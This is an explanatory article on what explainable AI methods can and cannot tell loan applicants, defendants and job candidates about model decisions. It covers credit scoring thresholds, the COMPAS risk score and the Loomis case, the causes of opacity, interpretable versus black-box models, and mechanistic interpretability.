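# What explainable AI methods can and cannot tell people affected by model decisions

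## Decisions made by models and what a refused applicant may want to know

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods to show people how a machine-learning model arrived at its output. Interest in it extends well beyond computer science because banks, employers, insurers and public agencies now use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, insurance or a benefit. An affected person, also called a "decision subject" in the literature, is someone an organisation makes such a decision about. The organisation is the decision maker, even when its staff do little more than pass on the model's output.

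### From past cases to a refusal

A predictive model is a formula, sometimes a very large one, for estimating something the decision maker cannot observe. In lending, as Freiesleben, Meding and König explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can know on the day of the application. The bank does have information about the applicant, such as income or debt, that tends to go together with repayment. These pieces of information are called features. To build the model, developers collect records of earlier loans, each with the borrower's features and whether the loan was repaid. A learning program adjusts the numbers in the formula until its estimates closely fit those outcomes. The finished model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, here an estimated probability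 of repayment.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank picks a threshold and lends only to applicants who score above it. The bank lends if p(x) > t and refuses otherwise, where x is the applicant's features, p(x) is the estimated probability and t is the threshold. If t is 0.90, an applicant with a score of 0.91 gets the loan and one with a score of 0.89 does not. The decision boundary is the line between the combinations of features that lead to a loan and those that lead to a refusal.

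The bank cannot choose the threshold t from data alone. If it sets t higher, it rejects more people who would have repaid, and if it sets t lower, it lends to more who will default. Freiesleben and colleagues call this an ethical choice that the decision maker has to make. So even a full explanation of how the model reached 0.89 would not include the bank's reason for requiring 0.90.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92 percent of EU banks deploy AI, but that figure covers AI of any kind, including customer support and fraud detection. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has looked at credit scoring separately. For the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), supervisors met 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. Those 10 made up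 about 67 percent of the large banks that had reported this use, which implies a total of roughly 15. The ECB's data for 2024 cover 110 large banks, according to Singh, Schupbach and colleagues in *AI's impact on banking* (2025).

Fifteen out of 110 is probably too low a figure for predictive models in general. Logistic regression, an older statistical technique, also learns from past cases and returns a probability, but Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats it as AI. The EBA included regression in its 2024 survey, so its *Special topic* on artificial intelligence describes most EU banks as using AI in areas that include credit scoring. Banks in the ECB workshops mostly reported that the model's score supports a human decision, although they often automate decisions on small retail loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explains the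 decision to customers who ask.

There is no comparable count for hiring. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, published in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), was that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions that seriously affect candidates and involve no meaningful human judgement. The employers volunteered, so the evidence is better on how the tools work than on how many firms use them. The software scores and ranks CVs, written answers and interview transcripts, mostly before a candidate deals with a person. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles and puts every eligible candidate through a personality assessment. Candidates could tell that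 software was involved, but employers often gave them only general information about it. The employers also use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the country. These questions apply a fixed rule and involve no prediction, and a candidate who fails one can usually see why.

### The applicant and four questions

Suppose someone applies for a loan with an income of 30,000 a year, debts of 12,000 and one year in their current job. The bank enters these features into its model, the score falls below the threshold, and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why, they could be asking at least four different questions.

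An applicant who asks "What counted?" wants to understand which features moved the score, in which direction and by how much. Their debts or their short time in the job may have lowered it most. A correct answer describes how the model treated this application, but it may be of no practical use to the applicant.

An applicant who asks *What can I change?* wants recourse, a change they can make to get a better decision in future. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a person who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct. They accept that they would not repay the loan as things stand, and they want to change both that fact and the decision. Paying off part of the 12,000 debt might achieve both, if owing less makes repayment more likely as well as raising the score.

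A refused applicant may believe the loan would have been repaid and want to contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong so that someone reviews or reverses it. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for contestation: the affected person needs enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision maker revoke the decision. An account of the model's computation may fall well short of that. Suppose the applicant owes 2,000 but the bank's records show 12,000 by mistake. The model can process the wrong figure correctly, and an explanation of its output can be accurate in every detail, even though the refusal has no justification, meaning reasons why it was right under the relevant rules.

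Accountability is a decision maker's duty to answer for its decisions to someone who can question, judge and sanction it, such as a court or a regulator. It concerns who chose the model, who tested it, who set the threshold and what happens to the bank if any of that was done badly. The applicant's three features have little bearing on these questions. Huang and Grote make a related distinction between challenging a single decision and defending the use of a model for everyone it will be used to assess. The defence rests on the model's overall record and its fairness. Developers and decision makers bear the burden of proof, and experts have to produce the evidence. In a challenge to a single decision, the affected person has to find the error.

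Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), question whether one explanation can serve all these purposes. They trace the idea to an influential 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, which listed understanding, contestation and recourse as aims of counterfactual explanations (statements of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change). In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have granted it if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or if the applicant had owed 50,000 less and earned 20,000 a year more. Both explanations are true, but age weighed most in the decision.

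The statement about age shows the applicant what counted, but it is something they cannot change. The statement about debt and income identifies something they can change but leaves out the main reason. It also shifts responsibility to the applicant by presenting the refusal as a problem with their finances. The statement about age reveals something about the bank's model that the applicant might be able to challenge in law, but they still would not know whether the bank was entitled to weigh age this way or who would have to defend the practice.

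Because the case is invented, it shows only that the aims can require different statements, not how often they do. The bank could give this applicant both statements. But a complex model can yield thousands of true statements of this form about a single refusal, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note. Somebody has to select the few that the applicant will see, and needs to know which of the applicant's questions those statements are meant to answer.

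### Simple models and explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to explain the model to the applicant. One is to use a model simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly, which researchers call an inherently interpretable model. Suppose the bank used a scorecard that gives one point for every 1,000 of income, subtracts one for every 1,000 of debt, and adds two for each year in the current job. The bank lends at 25 points or more. The applicant gets 30 − 12 + 2 = 20 points and no loan. Anyone with the scorecard can see that the debts took away 12 points and that repaying 5,000 would be enough to get the loan.

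The other way is to leave a complicated model as it is and apply a separate method to its output, which produces a post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in the output. Counterfactual explanations are also post-hoc. The scorecard's calculation is also its explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can match what the model does closely or poorly.

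Some of the models banks use are simple enough for a person to follow, and others are not. Singh and colleagues found that the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 25,000. A person can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but not a model that adds up the results of several hundred trees.

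A readable model can also leave an applicant's questions unanswered. The scorecard shows that an applicant loses one point per 1,000 of debt, but not whether that is a sensible measure of risk or whether the bank had the right figure for the debt. *GFGE* (2026), a paper that proposes a common framework for explanation methods, argues more generally that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's needs.

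Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. The two can give the same feature different importance and both be correct. For example, a more complicated model might give great weight to time in the current job below two years and hardly any above. If most applicants have been with their employer for a decade, a global ranking of features will put job tenure near the bottom, even though it may have been decisive for an applicant with one year in the job. Conversely, someone who suspects that the bank treats a whole group of people unfairly cannot confirm this from one local explanation, however accurate, because such a pattern shows only across many decisions.

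### Who explanations are for

Affected people are only one audience for explanations, and in practice often not the main one. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the audiences into developers, validators, operators and subjects. Developers need detailed, technically accurate explanations to find faults in a model. Validators, such as regulators and auditors, check whether a model meets the required standards. Operators are professionals who work with a model's output, such as loan officers, and need explanations they can act on quickly. Subjects are the affected people, who according to the paper should get accessible explanations that make recourse possible. This is reasonable, but it covers only one of the applicant's four questions.

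The same output can be useful to one of these audiences and nearly useless to another. If a list of SHAP values gives job tenure an oddly large share, a developer may recognise a fault in the training data, and a loan officer may decide to look at the file again. The applicant sees a number with no obvious unit and no indication of what would be normal. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), how people interpret such scores depends on their expertise, aims and knowledge of the context, and an explanation that does not suit its reader can lead to misplaced reliance even when its evidence is technically correct. A test in which engineers found an explanation method helpful is therefore weak evidence that a refused applicant would.

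Affected people differ from the other audiences in their position as well as their expertise. A developer who gets a confusing explanation can run the method again, and a regulator can ask for more documents. A refused loan applicant did not choose the model, usually knows of only one decision it contributed to, and depends on the lender for information. The lender's interests may conflict with the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to supply evidence that people could use to challenge their decisions.

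The banks that spoke to the ECB used explainability tools largely to monitor their own models and to check that the results were plausible. Most of them said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but the ECB found that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice.

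## Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity as three causes of opacity

A decision is opaque to the person it affects if they cannot find out the reasons for it. Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning. The decision maker may keep the model secret. The affected person may lack the technical skill to understand what the decision maker shows them. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, because a program that learns from large amounts of data does not calculate the way people reason.

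Opacity that comes from secrecy is deliberate, and disclosure ends it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology law, says the usual motives are protecting intellectual property and stopping people from "gaming the system". A large body of secrecy law supports both aims.

Disclosure does not help people who cannot understand what they receive. Burrell was mainly concerned with computer code, which most people never learn to read, and saw wider education as part of the solution. A refused loan applicant is unlikely to learn to read code in time to appeal, so in practice they usually need help from someone with the right expertise.

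Complexity remains even when experts can inspect a model. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, but the network does not divide the task into loops and strokes, so an engineer will not find those steps in its numbers. Scale can also make a model hard to understand. Nobody could keep a points table with 20,000 rows in mind, even though it involves only addition.

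### A secret score that may not need to be complex

COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, now called Equivant, treats it as a trade secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The model returns scores from 1 to 10, and 8 or above counts as high.

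Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk assessment tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate because the way COMPAS calculated it was a trade secret.

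In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the appeal. It accepted that Northpointe does not reveal how it weighs the factors. But Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, and could have pointed out any wrong answer. He could also have used other evidence to dispute the scores. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores do not determine the outcome. It also required reports that contain them to carry warnings, including one that the owner has withheld the weights.

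The court's reasoning applies much better to errors in the inputs than to errors in the model. Loomis could have noticed a wrong number of arrests, just as the loan applicant could notice that the bank has recorded a debt of 2,000 as 12,000. But neither Loomis nor the judge, who had no more information than he did, could have noticed if the model gave arrests too much weight. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

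Whether Loomis could have followed the calculation if Northpointe had published it is a separate question. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College produced evidence on it by comparing COMPAS with much simpler models. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their logistic regression on seven features of each defendant correctly predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years in 66.6 percent of cases. COMPAS did so in 65.4 percent. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that they then kept only two features, the defendant's age and number of prior convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random* (2018) puts the two-feature model's accuracy at about 67 percent. A later replication, *The limits of human predictions of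 recidivism*, found 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for its own simple regression.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, the risk assessment researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues mostly criticize another of the study's findings, that untrained volunteers predicted about as well as COMPAS. They object that Dressel and Farid in effect trained the volunteers by showing them only relevant facts and telling them after each answer whether they were right. This objection does not apply to the two-feature model. Holsinger and colleagues also argue that a risk assessment should identify problems an offender can work on, such as addiction or unemployment. That is a fair point against relying on age and past convictions, which an offender cannot change.

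The two-feature result shows that a model can be as accurate as COMPAS without being complex. COMPAS itself may still be complex, and Loomis could not have learned from this result why his scores were high. Both models are wrong in about a third of cases, possibly for different people.

Outsiders disagree about how complex COMPAS is. *Psychological AI* says it uses more than 130 variables and that nobody outside the company knows whether the formula is linear, meaning a plain weighted sum. Equivant has said that only six of the 137 data points go into the prediction, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the company's own documentation describes a weighted sum of two ages and several subscales, which by the paper's count draw on 40 questionnaire items. Equivant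 may be counting each subscale as one data point, but outsiders cannot check this.

### A public model that nobody can read, and a readable one that somebody cannot

With an open-weight neural network, the obstacle is complexity. The developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, so anyone can download the network and run it. Suppose the bank did this with a network of a million weights. An engineer acting for the applicant could enter the three features and calculate exactly the score the bank got. The bank would have hidden nothing about the calculation, and the engineer would have the skill to do it. But because of how a network stores what it has learned, the engineer could not tell from the weights why the score was too low. Some secrecy can also remain, since developers who publish their weights often keep the training data to themselves.

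Suppose the bank uses the short scorecard instead and prints it on its website. An applicant who reads the language poorly, or who does not know whether "income" means before or after tax, may still be unable to add up their points. A debt adviser could easily do it for them, because this kind of opacity depends on who is reading the scorecard.

A bank that does not know why its credit model is opaque to applicants can easily choose the wrong remedy. If the model is too complex to understand, publishing its million weights would not give an applicant a reason for the decision. A leaflet on how credit scoring works would not help if the bank keeps its scorecard secret.

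### Why people confuse the causes, and who gains

Real cases usually involve more than one of these causes, and the term "black box" covers all of them. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) describes some of the most widely used risk scores as "secret, black-box models", which leaves open whether publishing them would make them clearer. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS came out of years of conventional sociological research, so it does not belong in arguments about modern machine learning, where it became a standard example.

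Rudin and colleagues treat the complexity of COMPAS and its proprietary status as separate problems. COMPAS is complex because it uses many answers, which people enter by hand, and a typing error is harder to find among 137 answers than among three. Because it is proprietary, nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for an individual. The two problems make each other worse. Rudin and colleagues found defendants in Florida with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether someone had mistyped an answer, the program had miscalculated, or the model was meant to give those scores.

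Confusing these causes of opacity can help an organisation that would rather not disclose its model. If a lender blames the model's complexity, its decision to withhold the model looks like a technical necessity. If it blames the applicant's lack of expertise, the applicant becomes responsible for making sense of the decision. Public bodies can benefit as well. The Dutch tax authority helped assess claims for childcare benefits with a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told victims who tried to challenge it that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

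The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that outsource their algorithms have limited knowledge of them and refer questions to the supplier. An affected person may therefore face a decision maker who could not explain the model even if they wanted to. The sentencing judge in the Loomis case was in much the same position.

### When explanations take the place of disclosure

An organisation that persuades people its model is too complex to be worth disclosing can offer them explanations instead. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada object to this substitution in an article on the draft of the EU's AI Act. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see something for themselves, from communication, in which the organisation describes something it keeps hidden and decides what to include. Post-hoc explanations are a form of communication. If policymakers accept that nobody would understand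 the model anyway, they may settle for an explanation of it. The organisation can then meet its transparency obligations while keeping the model secret, and outsiders cannot check the explanation against the model.

The worry is greater because whoever produces an explanation can influence which features it cites. Two methods can pick out different features for the same refusal, and so can two developers using the same method. In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example, the bank could cite debt and income to the 65-year-old applicant and leave out age, which had weighed most. Without access to the model, the applicant could not find this out.

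Busuioc and her co-authors rely mainly on the wording of the draft AI Act. The draft would have let suppliers of AI systems meet most of their transparency duties with instructions for use and performance statistics. Supervisory authorities could demand source code and training data but had to keep what they learned confidential, so journalists and researchers could not follow it up. Lawmakers amended the Act before adopting it in 2024, so some of this detail is out of date. The article makes a good case that explanations can displace disclosure, but the draft's wording cannot show how often this happens. The objection also does not apply to a bank that both publishes its model and explains the refusal.

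Openness might harm such a bank, because both of the usual reasons for secrecy have some merit. Developing a good model costs money, and a competitor could copy a published one for nothing. Rudin and colleagues concede that it seems reasonable to protect a company that has put years of research into its product, but they argue that courts do not need the product, since academics have built simple models for free that predict reoffending just as well. This argument is strong for criminal justice, where researchers can work with public records, but weaker for lending, because banks hold the repayment data and outsiders can seldom test whether a simple model would do as well.

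Gaming is a more serious problem for some features than others. If a loan applicant learns that debt lowers the score and pays some of it off, the bank gets a safer borrower, so it has little reason to object. The applicant cannot change a past default. A benefits agency that treats unusual water consumption as a sign of fraud has more reason for secrecy, because a claimant who found out could run the taps to make their usage look normal. Tax authorities have a similar reason to hide what triggers an audit. But a model that people can fool this easily relies on weak evidence, and honest people subject to its decisions have an interest in knowing that.

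Neither motive justifies keeping the model from everyone. Loomis was not a competitor of Northpointe, and a court could let a defendant's expert examine a model if the expert agrees to keep it confidential. In a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice has addressed how far a trade secret can limit what an applicant may learn.

### What outsiders can do with a model they cannot read

COMPAS gives some idea of what testing is like without disclosure. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS*, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what the defendants did later. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica also concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even after allowing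 for criminal history and sex. To reach this conclusion, it had to make assumptions about a formula it could not see, including that the score falls by the same amount with every year of age.

Rudin and colleagues tested that assumption without access to the model. They looked for defendants with no criminal record before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. Plotted against age, the lowest scores form a curve, whereas they would form a straight line if every year of age lowered the score by the same amount. The raw score for general reoffending falls by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, but by 0.021 a year after 50. They conclude that ProPublica's finding about the effect of race is invalid. However, their reconstruction rests on further assumptions, and they call it a conjecture because only the company could confirm it. Anyone with a copy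 of the model could have settled the question about age by changing the age in one record and running the model again.

That test works just as well on a neural network with a million weights, because testing a model doesn't require anyone to read its weights. A researcher can change one feature at a time, or run thousands of invented applicants through the network and compare how it treats different groups. The loan applicant can rerun the application with a debt of 2,000 and see whether the bank's mistake was the reason they were refused.

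A bank could let outsiders test its model without disclosing the weights, by running the cases they submit on its own computers. But the bank would then control how many cases they may try, and they would have to trust that the model they are testing is the one that refused the applicant's loan. Outsiders who want to measure accuracy also need the records of past loans, because the weights do not show who repaid. If the bank does disclose the model, the applicant's adviser can run an explanation method on it independently and compare the result with the bank's explanation.

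## Why a fully disclosed neural network still gives no reasons

An outsider with a copy of a neural network can test it on as many cases as they like, but they will learn much less from reading it. Suppose the bank's network takes 20 features of each applicant, including income, debts and years in the current job. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and one output, the score. A unit is a small calculation that takes in several numbers and passes on one. A layer is called "hidden" only because it lies between the features and the score. Training sets the weight on every connection and the constant that each unit adds. Researchers call these numbers parameters.

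| Step | Weights | Constants | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features to first hidden layer | 20 × 64 = 1,280 | 64 | 1,344 |
| First to second hidden layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| Second hidden layer to score | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Whole network | 5,440 | 129 | 5,569 |

This network is tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. If the bank prints 400 parameters to a page, the refused applicant gets 14 pages. They can find the 64 weights for debt, because each of the first 1,280 weights belongs to a named feature. Some of the 64 will probably be positive and others negative. The remaining 4,289 parameters have no labels that refer to anything in the applicant's life.

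### What happens to the 20 features

Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds its constant. If the total is below zero, the unit passes on zero. Otherwise it passes on the total. The second layer does the same with the 64 numbers it receives from the first, and the output combines the last 64 numbers into a probability between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

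k = max(0, W₂h + b₂)

p(x) = σ(w₃·k + b₃)

Here x is the list of 20 features. The weights are W₁, W₂ and w₃, the constants are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the function σ turns the final total into a probability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) gives the same calculation for any number of layers.

The input 12 means a debt of 12,000. A first-layer unit combines money, years and whatever else the bank records into one number, which doesn't measure anything that has a name. A second-layer unit then combines 64 of those numbers.

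The network is hard to read mainly because it replaces negative totals with zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without that step all 5,569 parameters would reduce to 20 weights and one constant. The applicant could read these much like a scorecard, but the network could then do no more than a logistic regression.

### Why the parameters do not yield reasons

Because of that step, no weight has a fixed effect on the score. Two units are enough to show this, with debt measured in thousands. Unit A outputs debt minus six times the years in the job, and unit B outputs debt minus five, but each outputs zero if its result is negative. Together they change the score total by −2A + B. For the applicant, with a debt of 12 and one year in the job, A is 6, B is 7 and the change is −5. Another 1,000 of debt makes it −6. For someone with the same debt but three years in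 the job, A is zero and the change is +7, and another 1,000 of debt makes it +8. More debt therefore hurts the applicant and helps the other person, although the weight on debt is 1 in both units for both people. In the full network, debt can affect the score through 64 × 64 = 4,096 routes, and the other 19 features help determine which of them are active.

An engineer can do better than this for a single applicant. Once the engineer knows which units pass on zero, the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum of the 20 features. That sum gives the exact effect of small changes on this applicant's score, but only until a change switches a unit on or off. In the two-unit example, each 1,000 the applicant repays raises the total by one point until the debt is down to 6,000, and the next 1,000 lowers it by one point.

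A second obstacle is that a network can spread one concept across many units. An engineer looking for the unit that detects "too much debt for this income" might find 20 units that each contribute a little to it and also to other concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. Each unit then helps represent several unrelated concepts, which does little harm as long as those concepts rarely interfere with each other. The standard example was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

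Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, helped establish this explanation but disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that one main function per unit accounts for roughly 90 percent of what the units do. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. Even if Cammarata is right, a credit network in which every unit had a nameable function would still combine 128 units to reach a score.

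Training does not make the parameters readable. For each parameter, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error in the network's estimates, adjusts it slightly, and repeats this many times. The error does not depend on whether a person could name what a unit computes. The order of the units is therefore arbitrary. If the bank swapped two units in a layer along with all their weights, the printout would change but every applicant's score would stay the same. The applicant also cannot treat a large weight as a sign of importance, because the bank could double the constant and every weight going into a unit, and halve the weights coming out, without changing any score. A second training run from a different random start would produce a different printout, and perhaps a different answer for this applicant, even at the same overall accuracy.

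Training also keeps any pattern that helps predict repayment, whether or not it reflects a cause of repayment. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. An engineer who fully understood the network could answer only the first question.

Finally, nobody chose the network's rules, so an applicant has nobody to ask for the reasons behind them. If a credit committee had decided to refuse anyone with less than two years in their job, the applicant could ask its members why. The network's developers can explain why they chose these 20 features, these past loans and 64 units per layer. But nobody decided that debt should count for more when someone has just changed jobs, so there is no recorded rationale. The same may be true of a scorecard if a program chose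 its points. However, a credit officer can read "minus one point per 1,000 of debt", consider whether it is defensible, approve or change it, and then answer for it. Nobody can do this for the network's rules because they cannot read them.

### The case for models people can read

With the short scorecard, disclosure does give the applicant reasons, because a given debt costs everybody the same number of points, whatever their income or time in the job. A somewhat richer class, generalised additive models, keeps this property while replacing the fixed points with curves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the formula:

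y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each feature has its own curve f, so the bank could print 20 graphs and mark the applicant's position on each. The curve for debt might be flat up to 5,000 and fall steeply after that.

An additive model cannot represent the interaction in the two-unit example, where the effect of debt depends on time in the job. Developers can add terms for pairs of features, but 20 features make 190 pairs, and few applicants would study 190 extra graphs. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on models for financial decisions, warns that additive models, trees and lists of rules all become harder to follow as they grow. A model therefore needs to be short as well as transparent in form if people are to follow it.

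Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that organisations making decisions with serious consequences for people should build interpretable models instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. If an explanation always matched the network, the bank could use the explanation to decide and would not need the network. Otherwise, some applicants will get a wrong explanation and have no way of knowing it.

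Rudin also argues that the more inputs a model uses, the more likely a typing error becomes. Each COMPAS assessment uses over 130 factors, so if clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, Rudin calculates that more than half of all assessments will contain at least one error. At the same rate, about 18 percent of applications with 20 features would contain an error, and about 3 percent of those with three features would.

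Staff also know things the model does not take into account. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious, but not that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, cannot tell how far to adjust the score. A loan officer may know that the applicant left a secure job after many years for a better one. The officer can see from the scorecard that five years in the job would have given 28 points instead of 20, enough for the loan, but with the network would have to guess whether those years would have changed the decision.

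A bank would have less reason to accept these arguments if readable models predicted much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, at least for data made up of meaningful features such as age or income. Rudin cites another simple model, with three rules, that predicts as accurately as COMPAS, and a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. In that project, the choice of algorithm changed predictive performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, while readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and make larger improvements. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box. This is one experienced researcher's account, and others have since measured the difference in accuracy more widely.

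### What readability costs in accuracy

Some of the evidence less favourable to Rudin comes from credit scoring. Accuracy there is commonly measured by AUC. If each borrower who repaid is paired with each who defaulted, AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the one who repaid. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, models that combine many smaller ones, consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points, meaning they ranked three to five more pairs in every hundred correctly. Part of that gain could go to applicants who would have repaid but whom a cruder model would refuse, so accuracy matters to applicants as well as to the bank.

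The comparison depends heavily on which readable model is used. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Across 20 sets of tabular data (data in rows and columns, like loan records) and 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Twenty datasets are few, but larger studies have found similar results. Doohan and her co-authors reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets and found that neither consistently performed better.

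A large bank should be careful about relying on that review. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, although their advantage has narrowed over time. Half of the datasets of known size had 1,400 cases or fewer, far fewer than the loans a large bank has on record. Most of the networks whose number of hidden layers was reported had just one.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own additive model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories, such as whether a borrower will repay. They also removed whole regions of cases from the training data and tested the models on those cases, which resembles a bank starting to lend to people unlike its past customers. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's performance fell less than that of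 LightGBM, a leading tree ensemble. All 22 involved predicting quantities, so the result may not hold for yes-or-no decisions. The model includes every pair of features, with no separate step to select the useful pairs, so with 20 features it would have 190 extra graphs, one for each pair.

No single type of readable model is a safe choice for every dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. A bank would have to try several methods on its own records, and the methods that produce the shortest models take the longest to train. A poor choice can score much lower. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets. On one of them, XGBoost, another tree ensemble, scored 0.942 out of 1, a single decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476.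 On another, the three scored within 0.033 of each other.

Rudin is right that a model does not have to be unreadable to be accurate. For a loan decision based on 20 named features, the accuracy lost by using a readable model is often small, though not always zero. The bank is in the best position to measure the loss, since it holds the repayment records and can run both kinds of model on them.

The complicated model in these comparisons is often a tree ensemble, which most of the banks in the ECB's workshops used for credit scoring. Martens and colleagues count tree ensembles as black boxes alongside deep neural networks. Suppose the bank's model adds up the outputs of 300 trees, each of which applies four tests in a row. Each test is readable on its own, so superposition is not the problem. But the applicant's score is the sum of 300 numbers that depend on 1,200 test results, and hundreds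 of the tests may involve debt, with different thresholds. The effect of debt in one tree depends on the tests before it. Like the network, the trees are trained for accuracy, and no one chose their thresholds for a reason they could give the applicant.

Some decisions also have no readable model available. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), among them Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but acknowledge that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable form. An employer that ranks interview transcripts with a language model cannot simply switch to a scorecard, because somebody would first have to turn each transcript into a handful of features.

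### What researchers can recover from inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's units and weights, how it produces its output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a high standard for such accounts, which must predict what the network will do with new examples. Researchers must also be able to test them by intervening, for instance by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

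Researchers have met something close to this standard for a few narrow behaviours. One is how a small language model completes "When Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the keys to" with "Anna". Some components detect that Paul's name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the strongest results in the field. An equivalent finding for the refused applicant might be that 11 units together register high debt after a recent job change, and that switching them off would raise this applicant's score above the threshold. That would be a good explanation of what counted in the decision.

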